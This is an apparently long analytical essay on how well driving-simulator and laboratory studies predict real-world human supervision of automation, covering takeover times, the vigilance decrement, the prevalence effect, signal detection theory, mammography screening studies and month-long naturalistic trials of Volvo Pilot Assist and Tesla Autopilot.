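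Eriksson and colleagues do say that the method compares two distributions. If the road distribution is a shifted or stretched copy of the simulator distribution, a designer who knew the size of the shift and stretch could convert the simulator's 95th percentile into a figure for the road. But measuring the shift and stretch would take a road study, and they might differ for another car or another kind of request.

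Relative validity, in Blaauw's sense, concerns differences between conditions, and this experiment contains one such difference. In the simulator, the median time to resume control was 0.36 seconds longer than the median time to hand it over. On the road, it was 0.10 seconds shorter. Both gaps are small and the controls differed, so this reversal is poor evidence against the simulator, but it certainly doesn't support it.

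By contrast, the researchers correlated the workload questionnaire answers within the matched pairs and did not sort them. The correlation for overall workload was −0.03, and no part of the questionnaire showed a significant link. Eriksson and colleagues attribute this to the subjective nature of the answers and the small sample. With 12 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the data cannot rule out a moderate link. There is also little reason to expect two strangers to give similar ratings because they are the same age. Still, this was the experiment's closest test of whether one person's result in the simulator predicts a similar person's result on the road, and it found no sign of that.

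### When the same people drive in both

A study that puts the same people in both settings avoids the problem of comparing strangers. The experiment on the cannabis compound dronabinol did this with 24 drivers, who drove on a real road and then in a simulator on the same day. Their reaction times to a lead car matched neither in value nor in the order of the two doses. The same drivers also did a second task, in which they tried to hold a steady course, and the researchers measured weaving, the standard deviation of the car's position within its lane:

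| Setting | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 19.58 cm | 20.99 cm | 22.05 cm |
| In the simulator | 20.27 cm | 21.13 cm | 23.27 cm |

In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, the simulator and road results agreed well. The overall difference between them was tiny and not significant (p = 0.71), and people weaved more at the higher dose in both settings. But the lower dose, 10 mg, significantly increased weaving only on the road. In the simulator, people differed more from one another. A regulator with only the simulator data might have concluded that the lower dose was harmless.

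With the same people on the same drug, the simulator produced usable results for lane-keeping but misleading ones for car-following. The road and simulator versions of the car-following task differed more in some respects than those of the lane-keeping task. The lead car changed speed in cycles of about 50 seconds on the road and 20 to 40 seconds in the simulator, and a flat projected image makes it harder to judge the distance to a car ahead. People also always drove on the road first, so more time had passed since their dose when they reached the simulator. However, that applied to both tasks, so it does not easily explain why only one of them matched.

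The direction of the error also varies. People reacted to the lead car more slowly on the road than in the simulator, but drivers in the Southampton experiment by Eriksson and colleagues took over faster on the road. No single correction could therefore convert simulator times into road times for both tasks.

Albers cites a 2019 review by Wynne and colleagues that found no clear relationship between how realistically simulators reproduce a car and how valid their results are. More than a third of the studies of driving speed in that review showed neither absolute nor relative validity. A simulator's settings can still matter for a particular question. In an experiment by Bellem and colleagues, people's judgements of the comfort of automated driving in a moving simulator matched those from a test track under only one of the simulator's two settings.

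In one comparison that Albers describes, Poisson and colleagues (2020) repeated a simulator experiment on takeovers on a test track, using a car that appeared to drive itself but had a hidden human operator. Reaction times to takeover requests did not differ between the settings, but people in the real car interrupted their other activities more often and took over in different ways. Recording only reaction times would have made the simulator look like a good substitute, even though drivers divided their attention differently in it.

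Albers's own experiment compared displays for conditional automation in a static simulator and in an instrumented car on a test track, keeping everything else the same. The results suggested that the simulator had relative but not absolute validity, and that problems with a display were likely to be more pronounced on the track. A static simulator may therefore be adequate for finding which of two displays confuses people more, but understate how much either one confuses them.

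Researchers have studied ratings of felt control less. *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development* (Wei, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports closely related ratings. In the study, 22 professional drivers rated two steering-assistance systems, first in a car on a proving ground and then in an advanced moving simulator that ran the same control software. One system steers the car back when it is about to leave its lane, and the other keeps it near the centre. Overall ratings of interaction, safety and performance did not differ significantly between the settings, but drivers found the lane-departure system easier to override in the simulator, and its interventions felt weaker there. Steering tuned to feel easy to override in the simulator could therefore feel harder to override on the road.

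For these ratings, Wei and colleagues correlated each driver's score in the car with the same driver's score in the simulator. The correlations were moderate to strong, so drivers who found the system easy to override in one setting tended to find it easy in the other.

Their regressions are less reassuring. In the simulator, drivers' ratings of how far the car overshot the lane boundary accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in how safe they felt with the lane-departure system. In the real car, the same ratings accounted for none of it, so the relationship disappeared even though neither rating had changed significantly on average. With only 22 drivers and many regressions, some such differences will arise by chance, so the result needs repeating.

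### Eyes on the obstacle, hands on the wheel

None of these comparisons tests whether a measure predicts who will act when the automation fails. Testing that requires a dangerous event that drivers do not expect, which researchers can stage on a test track without endangering anybody. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three such experiments with 106 drivers, all Volvo Cars employees whose jobs did not involve developing or testing automation.

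The drivers sat in a Volvo with special software that very reliably followed the road and kept its distance from a car ahead. They were told to supervise at all times and knew they could override the car by steering or braking. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved to reveal either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it. The Volvo braked by itself in the first experiment, but in the other two it did not, so the driver had to avoid the object.

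The researchers also tried to keep drivers engaged. In the second experiment, written instructions stressed the driver's responsibility, and a warning appeared behind the steering wheel when a driver's glances suggested inattention. About a week before the third experiment, drivers received classroom training, including videos, on what the system could not handle. Some of them also got reminders to hold the wheel.

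The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the object. The researchers conclude that these drivers saw the object but did not grasp that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, looked more closely at how people respond to this kind of conflict. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to their responses. Trust seemed to matter, since the only drivers who crashed had high trust in the automation. This study is better read as a fuller account of the same problem than as independent confirmation, because the set-up is so similar.

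These results cast serious doubt on gaze and hand position, two of the most common measures of control. Someone using them would have judged most of the drivers to be supervising well. Reminders may even make the measures less informative, because once everyone looks ahead and holds the wheel, the scores no longer distinguish drivers who will brake from those who won't.

The 28 per cent figure should not be applied to ordinary roads. The researchers counted any contact as a crash, and a driver might reasonably prefer running over a rubbish bag to swerving at 70 km/h. There was no other traffic. Two staff members, including a backup safety driver, were in the car, so participants may have assumed that somebody would step in. The researchers had also told participants that the purpose was to evaluate their experience of "autonomous driving", which may have encouraged them to leave things to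 the car. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than most people would.

However, this closed track was closer to everyday driving than the motorway in the Southampton experiment in how long drivers went without having to act. The Volvo drivers had half an hour of highly reliable automation before anything in the lane required them to act. The Tesla drivers were in real traffic, but they had a request at least every 45 seconds, so the next one could hardly surprise them. Half an hour is still very short compared with the months owners spend with a car.

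### Why test drivers look so fast

Manufacturers have timed takeovers on a much larger scale than most researchers can. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, compares 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers with the 520 average times that Zhang and colleagues collected from published experiments. The mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds for the manufacturers and 2.72 seconds for the experiments. Almost all of those experiments used simulators, but that may not explain the whole difference.

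The comparison cannot support that conclusion, for several reasons:

- Manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch a prototype that they know may fail. Many participants in experiments were reading, playing a game or holding a phone when the request came.
- Test drivers get a lot of practice, which shortens takeover times.
- The manufacturers' figure averages individual takeovers, while each of the 520 published values is already an average over a group of people. An experiment with ten participants can count as much as one with a hundred.
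- The end point varies. Some researchers stop the clock when the driver's hands return to the wheel, others only at a deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way down.
- The situations differ in urgency, traffic and the way the car asks for help.

The manufacturers' means also varied, from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, a wider gap than the one between the two overall figures. A simple average of the four means could not be lower than 1.40 seconds, so the overall figure of 1.14 must give more weight to manufacturers that reported more takeovers, and it mostly describes the faster ones.

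Google's test drivers responded to failures in 0.84 seconds over 272 events on public roads, according to figures cited by Eriksson and colleagues. An earlier review, also cited there, found that people driving ordinary cars take about 1 second to respond to a sudden event in traffic, and that drivers of partially automated cars need another 1.1 to 1.5 seconds after a sudden failure. Google's drivers were about as fast as the people driving ordinary cars. Their response time may well be a correct measurement of what an alert professional can do, but it is not a sensible estimate for a car owner on the way home from work.

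When ordinary people drove on a real motorway in the Southampton experiment, their median takeover time was 3.08 seconds, longer than the mean from the published experiments. The takeover requests were not urgent, so this comparison is no fairer than the other, but it shows that takeover times on real roads are not always short. Liang and colleagues rightly warn that times from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. We cannot tell from the manufacturers' data how much of the difference is due to the simulator.

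### Response time depends on the event

Takeover time depends on what goes wrong and how it develops, so there would be no single true value even if researchers could remove all these confounds. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) varied the severity of steering failures that came without warning. Drivers' response times, how much those times varied and how drivers corrected the car all depended systematically on the severity of the failure and how mentally occupied the driver was.

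One explanation is that drivers respond once events have departed far enough from what they expected, rather than to the start of a failure, which they often can't see. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) applies a general theory called predictive processing to driving. The theory holds that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive, and that people's thoughts and actions serve to reduce the errors in those predictions. If that is right, a driver's response time should depend on how fast the prediction error grows and on how confident the driver was in the prediction.

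Suppose, as a simplified example, that an automated car starts to drift sideways when its side is 0.9 metres from the lane marking. An alert driver notices after the car has moved 0.3 metres. A driver who has come to trust the steering takes small deviations for normal behaviour and recognises a problem only after 0.6 metres. Both drivers then need half a second to turn the wheel.

| Driver | Drift speed | Response time | Room left when the driver responds |
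|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.1 m/s | 3.5 s | 0.55 m |
| Alert | 0.6 m/s | 1.0 s | 0.30 m |
| Trusting | 0.1 m/s | 6.5 s | 0.25 m |
| Trusting | 0.6 m/s | 1.5 s | None |

The alert driver takes three and a half times as long to respond to the slow drift as to the fast one, yet is safer in the slow drift, so judging control by response time alone would rank the two cases in the wrong order. Trust adds three seconds to the response in the slow drift and only half a second in the fast one, but the car reaches the lane marking in the fast one. The trusting driver's response time in the fast drift is 1.5 seconds, which looks excellent beside most published averages but is too slow to keep the car off the marking.

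This is also why a fixed warning period suits few situations. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed period can accommodate the variation between drivers and circumstances. They propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will need in a particular situation and add a buffer. The buffer should not be too long, because their review suggests that outcomes get worse again when the warning comes unnecessarily early. Such a system would depend heavily on its predictions, which would reflect participants' expectations if they were based on simulator experiments.

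A model of how response time varies with the event is therefore more promising to carry from the simulator to the road. Mole and colleagues built one from their data that accounts for the severity of the failure, mental load, and differences within and between drivers. It predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Simulators can probably supply some parts of such a model quite well, such as how long an alert person needs to turn a wheel. It is much harder to learn from them how large a deviation an owner will tolerate after months of good steering, because drivers who meet a failure every few minutes have good reason to react to small deviations.

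## Long watches, rare events and personal stakes in other monitoring work

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people whose jobs involve watching for rare events, including radar operators and, later, baggage screeners and radiologists. This research covers conditions that driving experiments mostly leave out, where almost nothing goes wrong for hours or years and a mistake can hurt someone.

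### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching for submarines missed more and more blips as a flight went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and report the occasional double jump. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals during a watch the vigilance decrement.

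In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is discouraging for carmakers that rely on telling drivers to stay alert.

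The size of the decrement depends on two rates. The signal rate is how often something worth reporting happens, and people detect signals better when they are frequent. The event rate is how often anything happens that the observer has to check, such as an ordinary step of the clock hand. A high event rate makes detection worse and the decline steeper, even when the proportion of events that are signals stays the same.

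The signals in this research are rare only by laboratory standards. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories that show a decrement even though signals came about 30 times an hour, close to the rate of failures in the Delft simulator.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) looked for the same pattern in simulated automated driving. Participants spent 40 minutes monitoring the road for hazards. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and they rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that hazard detection fell by 30 per cent between the beginning and the end of the drive. For a follow-up experiment by the same group, Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports a fall of up to 21 per cent after 40 minutes.

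In a Rice University statement, Greenlee concluded from the follow-up that drivers are not staying as alert as they need to, and that their alertness declines over time. The experiments support the second claim better than the first. They compare the early and late minutes of a session in which people were required to watch, so they cannot show how alert owners are when they set off in their own cars.

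### Does the laboratory create the decrement?

Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, argues that the vigilance decrement is "iatrogenic", a medical term for illness caused by treatment. In a vigilance experiment, someone else makes the observer keep watching a dull display. Hancock thinks the observer's falling attention is a sensible adjustment to these poor conditions and should not count as a loss of capacity. He holds the designers of such displays responsible and thinks they should remove the need for enforced monitoring.

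Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, reply that much real work does require sustained monitoring, and that performance also declines in realistic driving studies and military surveillance. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness* describes an experiment with four production cars (a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac) in which drivers showed a larger vigilance decrement with Level 2 automation than when driving manually.

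These replies refute the claim that the decrement exists only in laboratories, but Hancock's argument is mainly about enforced monitoring, wherever it happens. The wartime radar operators had not chosen their task either. People who buy Level 2 cars are a mixed case, since they chose the automation but probably not because they wanted to supervise it.

The opportunity-cost account, one of the explanations that Hemmerich and colleagues review, fits Hancock's view well. It holds that people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing a task against the value of what else they could be doing. If this is right, attention should depend heavily on the available alternatives, so a participant without a phone and a driver with one could differ greatly, even with the same display and failure rate.

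The best field evidence comes from breast cancer screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed readings of mammograms from 1,069,566 women by 360 experts in England, who chose their own pace and breaks. The share of cancers they caught did not change over as many as 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which for most experts took over two hours. Other measures did change:

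| Position since the last break | Women recalled for tests | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 s |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 s |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 s |

Most of the drop in recalls came from fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy improved. Case order probably does not explain the pattern, because in one arm of the underlying trial two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went on.

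Only four earlier studies had been done in real workplaces before that study, and their results were mixed. Wartime radar operators' performance declined after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. Norwegian radiologists detected slightly fewer cancers as a session went on, but their false alarms fell by more.

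The English result may show no decrement because the work was real, but the type of task could also explain it. Klein and Feltmate cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, whereas a driver has only a second or two to notice the car drifting out of its lane. The clock experiments may therefore be the closer comparison for drivers, while mammogram reading is more like reviewing a software agent's request that waits for an answer.

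*Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists working more than ten hours at a stretch. The rate of major discrepancies between their preliminary reports and the final ones rose from 1 per cent to 2 per cent in the last two hours.

### The prevalence effect

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even in tasks without time pressure. This is called the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people missed about four times as large a share of the targets when 1 per cent of images contained one as when 50 per cent did.

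The effect differs from what Mackworth studied. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas a screener's image stays up until the screener moves on. Screeners can still miss a target if they stop looking too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects in each image, decide faster that nothing is there, and raise fewer false alarms.

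Expertise does not remove the effect. Wolfe and colleagues found it in US airport screeners in 2013, and other researchers have found that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites both results and calls the effect stubborn. Wolfe's group had earlier tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find the rare ones, and that the bursts also increased false alarms.

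The practice drives and repeated failures in many takeover experiments resemble that remedy, because participants immediately see whether they reacted in time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who train with frequent signals still detect more of them after the signals become rare. A practice session may therefore make participants better monitors than ordinary users for the rest of the study.

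### Rarity and stakes in one formula

In signal detection theory, how well people can tell a fault from normal operation is separate from how readily they report one. Suppose that each time someone checks a system, they get an impression of how wrong it looks, which we can write as a number x. This number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is −d′/2 when there is no fault and +d′/2 when there is one.

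The distance between the two averages, d′, is the person's sensitivity. The criterion, c, is the value of x above which they report a fault or step in. A high c means that they need strong evidence before acting. With Φ standing for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, the two error rates are:

- misses, as a share of faults: Φ(c − d′/2)
- false alarms, as a share of checks without a fault: Φ(−c − d′/2)

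The best criterion depends on how common faults are and what each error costs. An impression x is e^(d′x) times as likely when there is a fault as when there is not. Stepping in is worthwhile when the expected cost of missing a fault exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

P(fault) × e^(d′x) × cost of a miss > P(no fault) × cost of a false alarm

Taking logarithms and solving for the value of x at which the two sides are equal gives the ideal criterion:

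c = (1/d′) ln[(P(no fault)/P(fault)) × payoff ratio]

The payoff ratio is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse off the person is than if they had correctly left the system alone, and the cost of a miss is how much worse off they are than if they had caught the fault. With d′ = 2 and both errors equally costly, the formula gives the following results:

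| Checks that contain a fault | Ideal c | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 12% | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

When faults fall from 50 per cent of checks to about 12 per cent, an ideal observer goes from missing 16 per cent of them to missing half, even though their ability to detect faults stays the same (d′ = 2). At the lower fault rate, moving to the stricter criterion, from c = 0 to c = 1, reduces their total errors from 16 per cent of checks to 8 per cent.

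Higher stakes can cancel this effect, because the formula multiplies the odds against a fault by the payoff ratio. If 1 per cent of checks contain a fault, c returns to 0 when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one check in 100,000 contains a fault, a miss has to be about 100,000 times as bad for c to return to 0.

The share of faults that people catch in a simulator is therefore a poor measure of their ability unless researchers also count false alarms. In the Delft experiment, intervening was always right, so there were no false alarms to count. Drivers could do well there by being good at spotting trouble or just by being quick to grab the wheel, and only the first is likely to last through a long period without failures. Mole and colleagues likewise warn that repeating a few kinds of failure can bias how participants respond.

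The same model helps explain the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate report that people usually become more reluctant to report signals as a watch goes on. Researchers dispute whether people also become less able to detect signals. A meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found an average fall in sensitivity of 0.71 in standardised units, but critics argue that part of such falls may be an artefact. If d′ stays at 3 while c rises from 1 to 1.5, detections fall from 69 to 50 per cent, but false alarms fall only from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent. In a session with 200 non-signals, false alarms would drop from about one to none. A researcher could easily miss that change and wrongly conclude that sensitivity had dropped.

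If the criterion accounts for much of the decrement, participants may be learning how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe supporting evidence from an analysis of 30 published studies, in which people began by expecting too many signals and then reduced their reports towards the true number. A driver who has owned a reliable car for six months has had far longer to learn that failures are rare. The end of a long experimental session may therefore be a better guide to daily use than the beginning, though even then participants probably expect more failures than owners do.

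The formula assumes that people look at the evidence and then decide. Someone who is daydreaming or reading a message never makes that decision. Klein and Feltmate note that such lapses are hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Both kinds of failure probably occur in cars. The Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it had the evidence, so their crashes look more like a criterion problem.

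### The same mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory

Researchers have compared laboratory and working conditions more directly in mammography than in driving. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. No radiologist reported recognising an added case while reading it. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

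| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False positives | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false positives was not. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so all 15 were visible.

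These error rates imply a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were less willing to report cancer in the clinic, as the prevalence effect predicts. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic (1.4 against 1.8). But only one radiologist read each case there, and with so few readings, chance could explain the difference in sensitivity.

The shift in criterion is much smaller than the shift of about 3 that the formula recommends for observers of roughly this sensitivity with equal payoffs. An ideal observer would make the clinic's pattern of errors only if a miss were about 80 times as bad as a false positive, whereas the figure for the laboratory is less than two. The radiologists may have cared far more about missing a real patient's cancer, which would offset most of the effect of rarity. They may also have adjusted too little to the change in prevalence.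 The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it changed rarity and stakes together.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in other ways, but argue that motivation is an unlikely cause, since radiologists should try harder when the patients appear to be real. They add that the ideal experiment is impossible because clinicians would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version in which 1 per cent of cases were cancers would need thousands of normal cases.

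By contrast, an earlier study, *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), found that radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035). In the laboratory, nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others, in a set with more abnormal cases than usual. Their performance also varied more from one reader to another in the laboratory. Such an experiment could exaggerate differences between people, much as Blaauw's simulator did between experienced and inexperienced drivers.

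Rarity and stakes alone can't explain why the two studies disagree, because both compared rare cancers in real patients with more frequent cancers in a test. Some of the disagreement could come from what the researchers measured. Evans and colleagues counted misses, while Gur and colleagues compared overall performance. A radiologist can distinguish cancers from other cases better in the clinic and still miss more of them. For example, a radiologist with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 in the laboratory would miss 16 per cent of cancers there. If the same radiologist had a d′ of 2.3 and a c of 0.6 in the clinic, they would miss 29 per cent.

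The choice of cases could also matter. Cancers often come to light because the first reader recalled the patient, so a set of known cancers can favour the original clinical reading unless it includes enough that the first reader missed. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring a new clinical reading of old cases, so their study is better evidence about misses. Neither study supports a general rule that people perform better or worse in a laboratory.

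### What participants and workers stand to gain or lose

The payoff ratio depends on what the person watching gains or loses, which may differ greatly from what society gains or loses. A fixed payment for taking part, like the voucher in the Delft experiment, does not affect the ratio. Participants lose almost nothing from a false alarm or a miss, so small considerations can determine the ratio, such as wanting to look competent in front of a researcher who is obviously interested in failures. That would tend to make participants quick to report a failure.

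In ordinary use, misses and false alarms both have real consequences. A driver who misses a failure may be injured, while one who takes over needlessly loses only a little comfort. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman causes her anxiety and uses up clinic time, but a missed cancer may not come to light for years. For someone with many routine checks to do, each false alarm also takes time they could spend on something else. If a miss would harm a stranger, they may give too much weight to saving time.

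These differences predict errors in both directions when researchers use a study to estimate how many faults people catch in ordinary use:

| Difference between the study and ordinary use | Study's estimate is likely to be | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faults are frequent in the study | Too high | Strong for visual search, including by professionals |
| A miss in the study harms nobody | Too low | Indirect; the mammography studies changed rarity at the same time |
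| Participants know that someone is scoring them | Too high | Untested on its own in the studies above |
| Users can save time or escape boredom by not checking | Too high | Mostly theoretical, from the opportunity-cost account |
| The study sets the pace and the breaks | Too low | Screening results from England, for images that wait |

Nobody has measured all these effects in the same task, so it is unclear how far they cancel out. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* varied both how common targets were and how much reward they earned. Unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. Rewards in an experiment are small compared with a crash or a missed cancer, so this does not show that prevalence would still have the stronger effect when the stakes are high. Larger stakes may not hold attention for long either, since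 Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards during a vigil improved performance only briefly.

A simulator with frequent failures is most likely to err by overstating how many failures a driver would catch when supervising a reliable car. In the car, failures are rare, the driver gets bored and no one is observing, all of which make failures easier to miss. The danger of a crash can offset these effects only if the driver believes a failure might happen. The direction of the error is harder to predict for an expert who sets their own pace and takes the potential harm seriously.

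Evans and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help separate the effect of rarity from that of stakes. Researchers would place known cases both in routine screening and in the follow-up clinic, where doctors expect to find much more cancer. Doctors in both places would believe they were treating real patients, so stakes would differ much less than between a clinic and a laboratory. An equivalent experiment for automated systems would place known faults in people's ordinary work at different rates.

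## Partially automated cars in everyday use

Planting faults in people's own cars would be dangerous, so researchers studying how drivers supervise automation in daily life mostly observe them without intervening, in what are called naturalistic studies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have carried out several such studies of partially automated cars. Volunteers borrowed a car fitted with interior cameras for four weeks and drove it like their own, using the automation when they wanted to.

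### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

The IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that ten drivers using Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as they were at the beginning. "Disengagement" meant handling a phone or the car's controls, or taking both hands off the wheel. The drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month. The IIHS originally announced that disengagement was more than twice as likely, but according to a note at the top of the publication, there were errors in the coding of the Volvo videos, so the researchers recoded all the footage and recalculated their results. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports the same upward trend for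 ten Volvo drivers.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed this group again together with two later ones. Group A (ten drivers) had the cars before Volvo changed the software. Group B (ten) had them after an update that kept the automated steering active more of the time, and group C (nine) after a second update that made the reminders to hold the wheel more urgent. Analysts watched the videos of highway driving and marked every second in which the driver was doing something that takes both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, pressing buttons, eating or grooming. The table shows the share of driving time that these activities took up:

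| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in group C were distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time with the system on, and this was true from the start. Drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, but more distracted with it in the next two. If the study had ended after two weeks, the results from these 20 people would have suggested that Pilot Assist reduces distraction.

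However, the evidence for the reversal is weak. On this combined measure, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant only for group B in the second fortnight and group C in the first. Groups A and B hardly used the system. In the second fortnight, the ten drivers in group B used it for a total of about 0.6 hours of the analysed driving, so their 24.7 per cent amounts to roughly nine minutes. One or two long meals at the wheel could have noticeably changed that figure. Group C used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours over the month, so its results are much better evidence, though they still come from only nine people.

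IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary for the public, states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, that is true only in the second fortnight. If we weight each fortnight by the hours driven, group A was distracted about 11 per cent of the time with Pilot Assist and 14 per cent without it, and group B about 11 per cent with it and 12 per cent without.

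The 2020 correction presents the figure of 17 as a change over time, which may confuse two comparisons. In the later analysis, group A's odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist in weeks 3 and 4 were 17.4 times as high as in manual driving and 9.6 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight. Either way, the drivers had their hands off for 6.2 per cent of about one hour, which is less than four minutes.

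It is unclear why group C was so different. Besides the new software, the researchers had changed the recruitment and training. Group C's members had to drive at least 100 miles a week on highways, and they recorded more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups. A researcher demonstrated the automation before they tried it, and their training emphasised its benefits, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limitations. The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may lead people to adapt sooner. People like those in group C matter most for road safety because they use the automation most, but a short study with inexperienced participants may describe their behaviour least accurately.

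The results also depended heavily on the choice of indicator. Group B's drivers kept a hand on the wheel for at least 99.9 per cent of the time with Pilot Assist on, so they would have looked like almost perfect supervisors in a study that recorded only hands. But their distraction rose, because eating, grooming and similar activities went from 1.1 to 24 per cent of the time, while use of phones and the car's screen and buttons fell from 6.7 to 1.3 per cent. Group A's drivers, by contrast, took their hands off the wheel more and manipulated phones more. In group C, phones and the car's controls accounted for most of the distraction, but drivers manipulated a phone for less than 1 per cent of the time. Much of the rest was probably just holding a phone, which the analysts also counted and which need not take a driver's eyes off the road.

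### What Tesla's reminders taught drivers

Many partially automated cars remind drivers to pay attention, and drivers can learn how the reminders work. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people (12 of them men) who had never used partial automation as each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system treated small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver's hands were on it. The car also had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it for this purpose.

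If the sensor detected no force for a while, the central screen silently showed a small icon of two grey hands, a line of text and a flashing blue light. The driver could dismiss the reminder by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it. If the driver did neither, usually after about 15 seconds, the hands turned red and a tone sounded, followed by two tones. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of the automated steering for the rest of the trip.

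The volunteers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage, and 16 ended in a lockout. Over the month, different indicators of how well people were supervising the car moved in different directions:

| Indicator | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
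| Time to put a hand on the wheel after a reminder | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

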